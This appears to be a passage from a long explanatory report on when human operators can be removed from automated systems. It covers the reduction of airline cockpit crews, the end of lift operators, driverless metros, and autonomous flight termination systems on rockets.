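Between the two cases the automation becomes 100 times more reliable, but the number of accidents the operator prevents falls by a factor of 160, because r also falls. A drop in r is plausible, since operators who rarely have to step in lose skill and attention. With r at 0.8, the operator would stop adding safety once L fell below 1.25 per million hours, and with r at 0.5 this would happen sooner, at 2 per million hours.

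Holbrook's numbers allow a rough test of whether airline pilots prevented more accidents than they caused. Pilots caused at most the 310 accidents that involved human error, since in some of those they were trying to recover from a problem they had not caused. They prevented more than that if at least one in 157,000 of the malfunctions they managed would otherwise have led to an accident. This seems very likely for the aircraft of that decade, but those aircraft were designed to have pilots, and one designed to fly without them would have a different L.

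In practice, engineers seldom know L or m. They can't estimate L well while rescues go unrecorded, and they can't read m from accident reports that mix failed rescues with accidents the operator caused. Good automation makes the problem worse, because it leaves too few accidents to estimate from. Holbrook estimates that where one operation in ten million ends in a fatal accident, the effect of a safety measure can take up to six years to appear in the statistics.

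Designers can also change m without removing anyone. The British rule that operators must not negate a correct safety action is meant to do this by blocking the mistake made at Three Mile Island while leaving the crew free to add cooling. The condition as written also treats all accidents as equally bad. If the accidents that operators prevent kill hundreds of people and those they cause mostly damage equipment, the comparison has to multiply each side by the average harm of its accidents, and an operator may be worth keeping even when L·r is smaller than m.

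## From five crew members to two: removing posts from the airline cockpit

A long-distance airliner of the late 1940s could have a cockpit crew of five: two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. Over the next four decades airlines removed all but the two pilots. They knew the quantities in the break-even condition no better than engineers do today, but each time they could cite equipment that did the crew member's job. The second pilot is harder to replace because the job is largely to check the first pilot and take over if necessary.

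| Post | What took over the task | First able to do it | When the post went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Voice radio | About 1930, over land | By about 1960, on ocean routes |
| Navigator | Inertial navigation | 1953, in a test | From 1970, on new long-haul aircraft |
| Flight engineer | Simpler, more automatic systems and central warning panels | 1965, on short-haul jets | 1982 on the Boeing 767, 1989 on the Boeing 747 |

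### The radio operator and the navigator

Early long-distance radio used Morse code, which a radio operator had to send and read. By about 1930 US airlines had voice radio on domestic routes, so pilots could talk to the ground themselves. Over the oceans, Morse got through where speech did not, so airlines kept radio operators on those routes until long-range voice radio improved after the Second World War.

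Navigators worked out the aircraft's position over the ocean from the stars, radio signals, and its speed and heading. An inertial navigation system needs no outside reference once its starting point is set. It measures acceleration, adds it up over time to get speed, and adds up the speed to get distance. In 1953 the engineer Charles Stark Draper and his team crossed the United States in a bomber steered by such a system, but the equipment weighed more than a tonne. In the early 1960s some airlines flew Atlantic routes without navigators by using Doppler radar, which measures speed over the ground from radio reflections. The Boeing 747 entered service in 1970 with three inertial units and no navigator.

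Neither radio operators nor navigators delayed the removal of their posts for long. Both professions were small and worked mainly on long routes, and the pilots who took over their tasks did not lose jobs. The flight engineer's seat caused far more trouble because pilots wanted it for themselves.

### The third seat

*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the flight engineer's post to 1935, when Pan American made it a formal position on its flying boats. Engineers made repairs in flight and at remote stops, managed engine power and monitored the fuel. On domestic routes much of this work later disappeared, and Douglas designed its four-engine DC-6 for two pilots. But a series of crashes led President Truman to order an inquiry in 1947. The following year US regulators required a flight engineer on newer transport aircraft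 with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes), although most manufacturers had opposed the idea.

An aircraft's weight is a poor measure of its crew's workload. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a workload assessment and certified the DC-9, a short-haul jet, for two pilots. Douglas had put the flight controls within reach of both pilots and the indicators within their view, and had simplified other systems.

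By then the third seat had become a union issue. In 1961 a federal board had decided that a pilot rather than a flight engineer should occupy it at one airline, so removing the seat would now eliminate pilots' jobs. When the Boeing 737 arrived in 1967, certified for a crew of two, its crew size depended largely on labour agreements. Arbitrators decided on three crew members for United Airlines in 1970, two for Aloha Airlines in 1971 because it flew in light traffic and fair weather, and three for Wien in 1973. Wien's pilots went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the crew to two, and accepted the cut two years later.

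### The dispute over the DC-9-80

In August 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9 with a digital flight guidance system, for two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) objected, and the same issue was about to arise with the Boeing 757 and 767. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981), an agreement with the union averted a walkout on 2 March 1981. Three days later President Reagan appointed three experts (a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general) and gave them 120 days to study the issue.

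ALPA argued that two pilots could become overloaded in busy airspace, that automation was less reliable than its makers claimed, and that a third person could watch for other aircraft and help if a pilot fell ill. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation left a third person bored and likely to distract the others. McLucas and colleagues acknowledged that both sides had money at stake but thought both were sincere about safety. They also noticed that pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to.

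Before certification, Douglas and FAA pilots had flown the aircraft as if for an airline. Each crew flew three days in a row, into busy airports by day and night, with simulated failures and a simulated pilot incapacitation. The evaluators unanimously concluded that two pilots were enough. ALPA objected that the logs showed numerous errors even though the workload had never become high, and asked what would happen when it did. The union wanted crews of two and three to fly the same difficult scenarios in a simulator. The task force rejected this test because differences in training, experience and personality would obscure the effect of crew size.

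### What the accident record showed

Each side already had accident statistics in its favour. Boeing found that two-person crews had a better record, but its three-person group included wide-body aircraft, which had higher accident rates. ALPA objected to this, then included turboprops, which had a worse record than jets, in its own two-person group. The FAA had also found an advantage for two-person crews, but its analysis included 50 accidents that its own criteria should have excluded. When the task force removed them, the advantage disappeared.

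McLucas and colleagues therefore started again with all 230 accidents to scheduled US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. In 74 of them, investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
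| All accidents, per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The task force found that only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of that difference came from turbulence injuries to passengers and crew on Boeing 747s. In the last row, three-person crews have the advantage instead, because their flights were about twice as long. The task force preferred to count departures because most accidents happen near airports.

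The lack of a significant difference is only limited evidence that the two accident rates were equal. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With numbers this small, the true rate per departure for two-person crews could have been anywhere from about half to 1.4 times the rate for three-person crews.

The other evidence was mixed too. In voluntary reports, two-person crews described straying from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews did. The task force gave this little weight because the difference did not show up in accidents or recorded violations. When three-person crews reported a near collision that they had noticed in time, the third member had seen the other aircraft first in 37 per cent of cases, close to the 33 per cent expected if all three looked equally well. In 12 approach and landing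 accidents with three people in the cockpit, the third person had warned of the deviation in only two. This count, like the pilot-error statistics, leaves out flights in which a warning prevented an accident.

The task force concluded unanimously that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It considered the remedy for distraction to be keeping cabin problems and unnecessary talk out of the cockpit. It also judged that two pilots could potentially fly the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310, and that an aircraft's size did not in itself require a larger crew.

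### The 767 and the accident record since

Boeing had planned to deliver the first 767s with three-person cockpits. After the report, the airlines changed their minds, and Boeing converted about 30 aircraft before delivery. United flew the first passengers in September 1982 with two pilots. Only the Australian airline Ansett kept a flight engineer on the 767, because its unions insisted. The long-haul 747 moved to two pilots in 1989, 24 years after the DC-9 had shown that a jet could fly without a flight engineer.

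Later accident rates are consistent with the task force's judgement. Holbrook's figures for the world's jets from 2007 to 2016, when nearly all of them had two pilots, work out at about 1.6 accidents per million departures, below both of the US rates for the 1970s, although the counting rules differ. Terrain warnings, collision-avoidance computers, better engines and better training account for much of the improvement, so the figures can't show that two people are safer than three, but they make it unlikely that removing the flight engineer did serious harm.

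### Why the count stopped at two

The case for removing a flight engineer was that the remaining crew could do the work. If one of two pilots is removed, the other may be able to do the work, but nobody else is there to notice a mistake or take over after a heart attack. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites FAA guidance on pilot incapacitation in the United States between 1980 and 1989. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. On charter and similar flights, there were 32 such cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot.

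Aviation doctors build the second pilot into their sums. Under the "1 per cent rule", a pilot may fly for an airline if the chance of incapacitation in the coming year is no more than 1 per cent. This is roughly one in a million per hour. Only about a tenth of flying time is so close to the ground that a sudden collapse is immediately dangerous, and the rule assumes that the other pilot fails to save the aircraft once in 100 such cases:

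1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour

The result matches the one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic equipment failures. If a lone pilot had no backup, every incapacitation would end in a crash, and the rate would be 1,000 times the target. Automation could replace the second pilot in this role only if it noticed the problem and landed safely in at least 999 of every 1,000 cases.

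European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in jets, and in turboprops with more than nine passenger seats. Regulators have certified some small business jets for one pilot, partly because a crash would kill fewer people.

### One pilot awake in cruise

Long flights often carry a third or fourth pilot so that crew members can take turns resting. Aircraft manufacturers proposed carrying fewer pilots by letting one sleep during cruise while the other flew alone, an arrangement called "extended minimum-crew operations". Single-pilot operations, with one pilot from take-off to landing, might follow later. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both ideas, which a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre conducted from 2022 to 2025.

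Pilots already fly alone for short periods. European guidance lets one of the two pilots nap for up to 45 minutes and then requires 20 minutes for that pilot to wake up properly. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) examined a much longer period of 120 to 150 minutes. The autopilot would be on throughout, and the lone pilot would have to call the sleeping pilot back if the workload became too high or a complicated decision came up.

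*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes two experiments. The first tested five two-pilot crews in an Airbus A320 simulator. The researchers had wanted ten crews, each flying twice, but could not recruit enough. The pilots arrived at three in the morning, and from half past six the first officer was allowed to sleep in the cockpit seat. For three crews, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the full two and a half hours and had the same fire 40 minutes afterwards.

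The second experiment used an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) had crews handle a passenger's worsening illness on the way to Buenos Aires and, on another flight, the loss of two hydraulic systems. The resting pilot waited awake in a briefing room or at the coffee bar, returned about two minutes after the call, and could not help for the first 15 minutes. Niedermeier and Buch were looking for possible hazards and state that they had too few participants to estimate how common these would be.

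In a 1971 simulation that Zon and Roelen cite, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. No available sensor detects the same range of problems as reliably as another pilot. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but an incapacitated pilot would wait an average of seven and a half minutes for the next visit, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

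Four of the five A320 crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. Crews also reported boredom, which fits older research on sustained attention. In a survey of European pilots, those who answered the relevant questions had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define "subtle incapacitation", and the figure probably includes many tired pilots.

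Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. It did not measurably slow the A320 crews' response to the engine fire, but one of the three woken pilots felt unfit to act, and the captain had to complete the procedure alone. In the A350, most participants found it hard to make the returning pilot wait a fixed time before resuming work, especially when that pilot was the captain. If the cabin loses pressure at about 10,700 metres, a sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand what is happening and put on a mask.

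Two pilots can check each other's decisions. One A350 pilot chose an unsuitable diversion airport while alone, and the crew corrected the choice only after the second pilot returned. Software can do some predictable checks, such as whether an entered number is plausible, but Zon and Roelen found no substitute for a colleague who can question a decision.

**Briefing.** After an interrupted rest, the A320 crews struggled to work as a team again. The experimenters had given them no handover procedure, so providing one might help. Zon and Roelen recommend that the pilots discuss diversion airports and their weather before one goes to sleep, and that the aircraft show the returning pilot a summary of what has happened since.

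Toilet breaks were also a problem. Healthy pilots go to the toilet a little more than every two hours on average, and the proposed shift is longer than that. A lone pilot who couldn't wait would have to hand control of the aircraft to someone who had just woken up.

### Equivalent level of safety

A new way of operating has an equivalent level of safety if it is at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Whoever proposes the change may remove a safeguard if they show that another makes up for it.

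Experience can't prove in advance that a new type of operation is as safe as the old one. If one flight in ten million ends in a fatal accident, the new operation would need about 30 million flights without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse. The 1981 task force could draw on more than 19 million departures by jets with two-person crews. Zon and Roelen had no such record for airliners with one pilot awake, so they went through 25 situations, from a change of route to a hijacking, and asked what the second pilot contributes to each and what could take that pilot's place.

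For many of them, the answer was a system that nobody had described in enough detail to assess, so Zon and Roelen concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not quantify any loss of safety, and could not have done so with five crews in one simulator and a small sample in the other.

Their method was also stricter in places than overall equivalence requires. It required a monitoring system to detect incapacitation about as fast as a colleague would. But if a pilot loses consciousness in steady cruise, the autopilot keeps flying, and a few minutes' delay in detection matters only if something else goes wrong. Fast detection is more important when a confused pilot is still operating the controls.

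The largest gap was in the information from manufacturers. In 2022, Airbus presented aims that included managing drowsiness and incapacitation, reducing workload and allowing a safe toilet break, but Roelen and van Droogenbroeck write that the manufacturers did not explain how they would achieve such aims. Yet Airbus, Dassault and Embraer all belonged to the project's consultation group (Ferraiuolo, 2025, *Final report on stakeholder engagement*). The result therefore applies to today's cockpits, and outsiders have not tested the manufacturers' unreleased designs.

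### Who wants the change

With fewer pilots on board, airlines could save the wages of a third or fourth pilot, and manufacturers would have an aircraft to sell that is cheaper to run. Cathay Pacific worked with Airbus on using fewer pilots in the A350. Zon and Roelen doubt that airlines would save much unless regulators also relaxed the limits on working hours, and they found no sign that regulators plan to do so.

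Pilots' unions have jobs to protect, as they did in 1981, but this time the regulator's own study supports their main objections. FLYER reports that the European Cockpit Association considers the single-pilot airliner stalled for now. In Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, a statement attributed to the international pilots' federation IFALPA likewise calls the study "not a final verdict". Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) raise much the same concerns about sensors, boredom and toilet breaks in a medical journal. Simons also worked on the European study, so the paper is not independent confirmation.

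EASA was nervous about the subject. According to Ferraiuolo, it asked the researchers in 2023 to stop promoting their website and kept them away from public conferences. Dubois, in *Daily Memo*, saw the final report as a sign that the agency had changed its mind, but EASA says the outcome matched its expectations. It now wants manufacturers to develop a "Smart Cockpit" that monitors the crew's alertness and reduces their workload, and to prove its benefits first on flights with two pilots. Starting with two pilots makes sense because a monitor that misses a drowsy pilot does little harm when a second pilot is present, and those flights would provide the record that the European researchers lacked.

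Single-pilot operation from take-off to landing is further away. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck point out that the aircraft would have to detect an incapacitated pilot almost instantly when near the ground, then choose an airport and land by itself. Garmin Autoland already lands small aircraft this way, but a system for large airliners would have to work in many more conditions and after many more kinds of failure. An aircraft that met this requirement could fly almost the whole trip by itself, and the pilot would be there mainly to make decisions that nobody had foreseen. A second pilot on the ground could help with those, but assigning one to each aircraft would save no labour, and one shared among several aircraft might be busy when needed. Either arrangement would also depend on a secure radio link.

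Small cargo aircraft may lose their only remaining pilot before airliners go from two pilots to one. A crash of a cargo aircraft with nobody aboard would endanger only people on the ground and in other aircraft, so designers do not have to match the safety of an airliner full of passengers. In November 2023 the US company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft that often carries freight, with nobody aboard and a remote pilot supervising.

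## Lifts, metros and rocket ranges: where the operator was removed

Airlines cut cockpit crews to two pilots, but lift owners and some metro companies removed the operator entirely. American rockets that stray off course can now destroy themselves without an order from the ground. In each case, a machine could do the main part of the job years before the person left, and many metro trains that drive themselves still have a driver at the front.

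### What a lift operator did

The operator of an early electric lift controlled the motor with a lever and had to stop the car level with the landing, because people tripped if it was a few centimetres too high or too low. The operator also worked the doors, turned passengers away when the car was full, called out the floors and calmed people when the lift got stuck. In large office buildings, a "starter" in the lobby told each operator when to leave so that the cars did not all travel together.

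Machines took over these tasks one at a time. Several of the dates below come from the lift engineer Stephen Nichols, quoted in The Health Care Blog.

| Operator's task | What took it over | Available from |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the floor | Push buttons | 1892 |
| Keeping the car still while a door is open | Door interlocks | Early 20th century |
| Stopping level with the landing | Automatic levelling | By the 1920s |
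| Remembering where to stop | Signal control | 1924 |
| Opening and closing the doors | Automatic doors | 1948 |
| Running a large office lift without an operator | Automatic group control | 1950, in Dallas |

With signal control, the operator pressed a button for each floor passengers asked for, closed the doors and started the car, which then stopped at the right floors by itself. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* describes one early system that also let only one car in a group answer each call. Operators worked for about 25 years in lifts that were already mostly automatic.

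New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) dates the first driverless lift to 1900, half a century before Nichols's Dallas installation. Both dates can be right because they refer to different machines. A simple push-button lift answered one call and ignored all others until the trip was over. If it took 40 seconds to carry one person up and return, it could move 90 people an hour. An operator who took 12 people at a time on a 150-second round trip could move 288. The push-button lift was good enough for a small apartment house, but it would have caused queues in an office tower at nine in the morning.

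Passengers also had to trust the machine. According to the radio programme, people stepped into the driverless lift, saw no operator and walked straight out. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* says operators were kept both because they still performed essential tasks and because they gave passengers confidence. New York's subway kept attendants in the lifts at several very deep stations long after passengers could press the buttons themselves.

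### The 1945 strike

In September 1945, New York's lift operators went on strike and much of the city's business stopped. The radio programme puts the lost taxes at 100 million dollars. In the popular version of the story, the strike persuaded building owners and the public to accept operatorless lifts, which they had rejected for 45 years.

The timing fits this story only loosely, because New York had been through such strikes before. *Left in the Lift*, a 1930s newspaper report from Papers Past, describes one that stopped the lifts in a 42-storey office building for four hours and spread to 17 smaller buildings. The report calls it a small-scale repeat of a building workers' strike the year before. Neither strike ended the lift operator's trade, and owners of tall buildings could not yet buy a system that managed a group of lifts without operators.

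New York did not lead the move to automatic lifts. In 1953, according to a news report reproduced by Pessimists Archive, manufacturers said that Chicago had installed more fully automatic office lifts than any other American city. A Chicago union with 4,000 operators and starters was campaigning against them. If the 1945 strike had been the main cause, New York should have been first. This is only weak evidence, because it rests on the manufacturers' claim and Chicago had its own labour disputes. A proper test would compare orders for automatic lifts in both cities before and after 1945.

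The strike more probably sped up a change that had other causes. It showed owners how much they depended on their operators just before manufacturers could offer a replacement. The change was still slow, because owners had to rebuild each group of lifts and usually waited until the old equipment wore out. In a 1960s report on Realtime1960s, a union official still expected the trade to last another decade in New York.

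The economist James Bessen compared the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census with those of 2010. Lift operator was the only one whose disappearance he attributed mainly to automation. Many other jobs lost some of their tasks to machines but survived because people still had to do the rest.

The lift operator's presence had discouraged crime, although nobody had listed this among the lift's functions, and building owners had to provide security in another way once the operator was gone. The 1960s report describes women who would not board an empty automatic lift and waited until half a dozen people were inside. Some newer buildings put television cameras in the cars, and the doorman watched the screens in the lobby. One doorman recalled seeing a stranger on the screen, going after him and throwing him out.

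### Four grades of train automation

A metro driver's job also consists of several tasks, which railway engineers use to define four grades of automation.

| Grade | Driving and stopping | Doors and departure | Emergencies on the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver, while equipment enforces signals and speed limits | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Automatic | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Automatic | Attendant or automatic | Attendant |
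| 4 | Automatic | Automatic | Control room and mobile staff |

London's Victoria line reached grade 2 when it opened in 1968. Engineers had tested the equipment on short stretches of two older lines from 1963. Coded signals in the rails set the train's speed, and the operator closed the doors and pressed two buttons to start it. Each train needed only that operator, whereas other Underground trains had a driver and a guard. Every Victoria line train still has an operator in the cab. The usual example of grade 3 is London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987 and has an attendant who walks through the train and can drive it if necessary.

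Grade 4 began on new lines. In 1981 Kobe, Japan, opened an elevated line to an artificial island, with trains that needed no staff aboard. Lille, France, followed with a driverless metro in 1983. Both lines had their own track and platform walls with doors, so their designers did not have to fit the system around existing drivers, trains or stations.

Old lines can also be converted to driverless operation, as Paris did with line 1, which dates from 1900 and is one of the city's busiest. Its operator, RATP, had already opened a new driverless line in 1998. Work on converting line 1 began in 2007, and the project cost about 600 million euros, including new trains. Workers installed platform doors at all 25 stations, mostly at night. The first driverless trains carried passengers in November 2011 and shared the track with driven trains until the last drivers left the line in December 2012.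 RATP had negotiated with its staff in advance. More than 200 drivers moved to other lines or other jobs, including supervisory ones, and none had to leave the company.

The cost of such a conversion depends on its timing. International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* reports that, according to UITP, the international association of public transport, conversion requires new signalling, new or heavily modified trains, and protection between platforms and tracks. UITP estimates that the investment can pay for itself within ten years if the old equipment is due for replacement anyway. A metro that has just bought trains with cabs has much less reason to convert.

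At the end of 2018 the world had 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities, totalling 1,026 kilometres, according to TMB's *Informe 2018* (2019). The total had reached 1,686 kilometres by 2023. Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* reports that driverless lines still made up only 9 per cent of the world's metro network. About 50 projects should add another 1,751 kilometres by 2030, or some 250 kilometres a year, almost twice the pace of the preceding five years. Riyadh has the longest driverless network in the world, at 176 kilometres (Hilotin, *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros (as of 2025)*).

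### What a driver adds to an automatic train

Platform doors are a large part of the safety case for driverless metros. A train entering a station at 50 kilometres per hour needs roughly 75 metres to stop in an emergency, plus 14 metres for each second the driver takes to react. A driver can therefore do little for someone who falls a few metres in front of the train. Platform doors prevent such falls whether or not the train has a driver. UITP found platform doors at 85 per cent of stations on automated lines.

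This makes accident and punctuality figures hard to interpret. Driverless lines tend to be newer, with better signals, younger trains and closed-off tracks, so a good record does not show that removing the driver helped. Even a comparison of line 1 before and after its conversion would mix the effects of the new doors and trains with those of automation. Automatic driving makes running times more regular, but a grade 2 line already has that benefit. Grade 4 mainly adds flexibility, because the operator can put extra trains into service without finding drivers for them.

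In June 2019 a driverless train on a seaside line in Yokohama set off backwards from a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had stopped the command to change direction from reaching the motors, but other equipment registered the change as complete. A driver would probably have noticed the wrong direction at once, and the company put drivers back on the trains for almost three months while it corrected the fault.

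But a worse accident happened in Washington in June 2009 with a driver at the front. The signalling system failed to detect a stopped train, and an automatically driven one ran into it. The driver braked too late, and nine people died, including her. A driver can correct an automatic train only if she can see the danger in time to stop. The transit agency switched its trains to manual driving and did not restore automatic operation on every line until 2025.

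The stronger reasons for keeping someone aboard concern what happens after the train has stopped. Many of London's deep tunnels have no room for a walkway beside the train, so passengers have to leave through its end and walk along the track. Someone must first make sure the power is off and no other train is coming. A stopped train is safe only while its passengers stay calm, because they may force the doors and walk out if nobody explains a long stop. Metro operators call this spontaneous evacuation, and UITP lists a 2025 paper on how it affects driverless lines.

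Drivers on older lines also watch for people on the track and check that nobody is caught in a door, which is difficult at curved platforms. Cameras and sensors can do some of this, but they have to work at every station before any driver can be removed. The drivers' unions can also stop the trains while the company is still preparing to replace their members. Community of Metros' *Metro Automation*, a study by a group of metro operators, covers staffing and emergencies as well as platform doors. Its cases include Madrid's line 6, an existing line.

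### How an officer decided to destroy a rocket

A rocket whose steering fails may be heading for a town, and it can't stop and wait for instructions as a metro train can. For decades, one person at US launch sites, the mission flight control officer, was responsible for stopping it. Phipps describes the procedure in *30th safety personnel prove integral to automated system’s integration*. The officer watched tracking data on a screen and compared the flight with the planned path and with zones the rocket must not threaten. If the rocket broke the rules, the officer sent two commands, "arm" and "destruct". Explosives then opened the tanks and dispersed the propellant, so the rocket lost thrust and the debris fell in a controlled area.

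What matters most is where the rocket would come down, not where it is. The point where it would land if its engine stopped now is called the instantaneous impact point. Suppose a rocket is 30 kilometres up and climbing at 1,000 metres per second. Without air resistance, and over a flat Earth, it would fall for

fall time = (u + √(u² + 2gh))/g ≈ 230 seconds

where u is its climbing speed, h its height and g the acceleration of gravity. Now suppose that a fault makes the engine push sideways at 20 metres per second squared. Each second of thrust adds 20 metres per second of sideways speed, which moves the impact point by 20 × 230 metres, or 4.6 kilometres. If radar, radio link, display and officer together take three seconds, the impact point moves almost 14 kilometres before anything happens.

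Range officials therefore had to set their limits well inside the area that was actually safe. In *New automated system ensures launch safety*, Gifford quotes the safety chief at Vandenberg, the launch site in California, as saying that such delays and the officer's response time forced "conservative assumptions". An onboard computer reacts faster, so the rocket can use more of the available space.

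The old system also needed a lot of equipment. The National Research Council's *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000) lists radar transponders, two or more command receivers on each vehicle and spare batteries to power them. On the ground, antennas had to keep the rocket in view, and the Air Force needed several days to switch a range from one type of rocket to another.

### Putting the officer's rules on board

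An autonomous flight termination system is a computer on the rocket that makes this decision without asking anyone. It has its own sensors, usually satellite navigation receivers and instruments that measure acceleration and rotation, and works independently of the rocket's guidance. Safety analysts write the rules for each mission before launch. Simpson, in *Autonomous Flight Safety System*, sets out the types that NASA developed:

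| Rule | When the rocket breaks it |
|---|---|
| Threshold | A value such as speed passes a set limit |
| Boundary | The rocket or its impact point leaves the corridor or enters a forbidden zone |
| Gate | The rocket or its impact point is on the wrong side of a line, which may move with the planned flight |
| Green time | The rocket has flown too long without valid tracking data |

Analysts can combine these rules, and a rocket that breaks one is not necessarily destroyed. Green time covers the case where the computer can no longer determine its position. In the example above, the protected zone is 50 kilometres to one side of the impact point, and a fault could move that point into the zone in about 11 seconds, so the rocket's green time would have to be shorter than that.

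The officer's job is easier to automate than a pilot's because none of the rules requires the computer to understand why a rocket has gone off course. But writing down the officer's judgement was still difficult. Simpson said that the software had to "emulate a Range Safety officer's mind" and that nobody had written requirements for this.

NASA first tested the system on cheap vehicles. In February 2005 its engineers drove it around the Kennedy Space Center in a van, with a speed limit and a boundary as its rules, and in September they flew it in a single-engine plane. On a small research rocket in April 2006, one type of satellite receiver lost its signal at ignition and never recovered it, while another type kept working.

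The most revealing test flew on SpaceX's Falcon 1 on 21 March 2007. The engineers had placed an artificial forbidden zone on the rocket's normal path. Both processors issued the destruct command when the rocket's predicted impact point entered the zone and withdrew it when the point left. They issued it again when the rocket broke a rule meant to catch erratic flight. One processor registered the end of the first stage's burn too early because of bad satellite data.

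### Thirteen flights beside the officers

In parallel running, a machine does the job alongside the person but has no authority, so engineers can compare the two before anyone depends on the machine. *Case Studies in Verifying Spacecraft Autonomy* (Prokop, Dorney and colleagues, 2021) reports that the autonomous system flew this way on 13 Falcon 9 launches while officers kept control of the explosives.

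Thirteen flights can't establish that such a system is reliable enough. Prokop and colleagues give the requirement as 99.9 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence. To show this through flights alone, SpaceX would have needed about 3,000 without a failure. After 13 successes, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 21 per cent at the same level of confidence. Most of these flights also required no action from the officer or the computer, so they mainly tested whether the computer would leave a healthy rocket alone. The evidence that it would destroy a stray one had to come from simulations, component tests and experiments like the artificial zone of 2007.

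On 19 February 2017, a Falcon 9 carrying supplies to the International Space Station became the first rocket on a US range to rely on the automatic destruct system. SpaceX wanted the system partly because it planned to land two boosters of its larger Falcon Heavy at the same time, which could have overwhelmed the manual system, according to Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos*. The company also estimated that the automatic system would halve its range-related costs.

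Bob Cabana, then director of the Kennedy Space Center and a former shuttle commander, argued that the change would also be safer. An officer who sees a rocket approaching a limit may destroy it even though its guidance is already steering it back, while a computer can wait until the last moment to see whether the rocket recovers. Auto GCAS has the same advantage in fighters. Cabana recalled that shuttle astronauts used to visit the officers before a launch and show them pictures of their children.

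The US military then made the system compulsory. Defense Daily mentions an implementation memorandum of November 2019. Under the resulting rule, according to Space Launch Delta 30's *Flight Termination System*, users of the Florida and California ranges had to change over by 1 October 2025. The FAA, which licenses commercial launches, has approved such systems for SpaceX, Rocket Lab and Virgin Orbit. United Launch Alliance, whose Atlas and Delta rockets flew without one, promised one for its new Vulcan rocket.

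### When the safety system destroys a good rocket

Japan's small Kairos rocket shows a drawback of automating this decision. Space One has launched it three times, and each time the autonomous system ended the flight. *3rd time’s the charm?* recounts that the first flight, in March 2024, ended five seconds after lift-off because speed and thrust were lower than expected. Space One later found that it had predicted too much thrust. The second rocket, in December 2024, lost control and did leave its path.

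The third, on 5 March 2026, destroyed itself after 68.8 seconds with five satellites aboard. The company told reporters at the time that it had found no significant abnormality in the flight, according to GMA Network. In August it gave the probable cause, which sorae's *スペースワンが「カイロス」3号機の飛行中断について原因究明結果を報告* (2026) explains. Static electricity had built up on the rocket and sent electrical noise into a cable inside the safety system, which reset the communication software. For a moment, one of the system's two channels could not reach the device that fires the first stage's explosives. The system detected a risk that it might soon be unable to destroy the rocket, so it destroyed it.

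The software followed its rules correctly, and nobody on the ground was in danger. An officer with normal tracking data might have let the rocket continue, but would have risked other people's safety, because the rules are meant to prevent a rocket from flying when it can't be destroyed. A better design makes this dilemma rarer. The Falcon system has to tolerate any single fault without setting off the explosives by mistake, whereas a brief fault in one channel was enough to set them off on Kairos. Space One plans to remove static charge, protect the equipment better against noise and change the reset function.

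The mistake also killed no one, because Kairos carried no people. Before letting astronauts fly with the autonomous system, NASA wanted to be confident that the system would not issue a destruct command by accident.

### Conditions for removing the last person

The dates show how unevenly these changes happened.

| Post | A machine could first do the task | The person left |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of a large office lift | 1950 | Building by building, over roughly two decades |
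| Metro driver on a new line | 1968 for driving, 1981 for the whole job | 1981 in Kobe, 1983 in Lille |
| Metro driver on Paris line 1 | The same | 2012 |
| Officer who could destroy a rocket | 2007, in a test | 2017 on the Falcon 9 |

In all three industries, engineers were able to remove the operator more by preventing unexpected events than by building machines that could handle them. A lift moves in a closed shaft, platform doors keep people off the track, and range officials clear ships and aircraft from the area under a rocket's path. In terms of the break-even condition, these measures leave fewer accidents for an operator to prevent.

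Each machine also has a safe state. Lifts and trains can stop, and a rocket can be destroyed over an empty sea, which is safe only for the public, the people the system has to protect. The rules for reaching these states are simple enough to write down in advance: do not move with a door open, do not enter an occupied section of track, do not let the impact point cross a set line.

In all three cases, automation ran alongside human operators before replacing them. Lift operators spent decades in cars that stopped by themselves, Paris mixed driven and driverless trains for a year, and range officers worked 13 launches alongside a computer that could not act. This overlap gave people time to find faults while the old system still worked.

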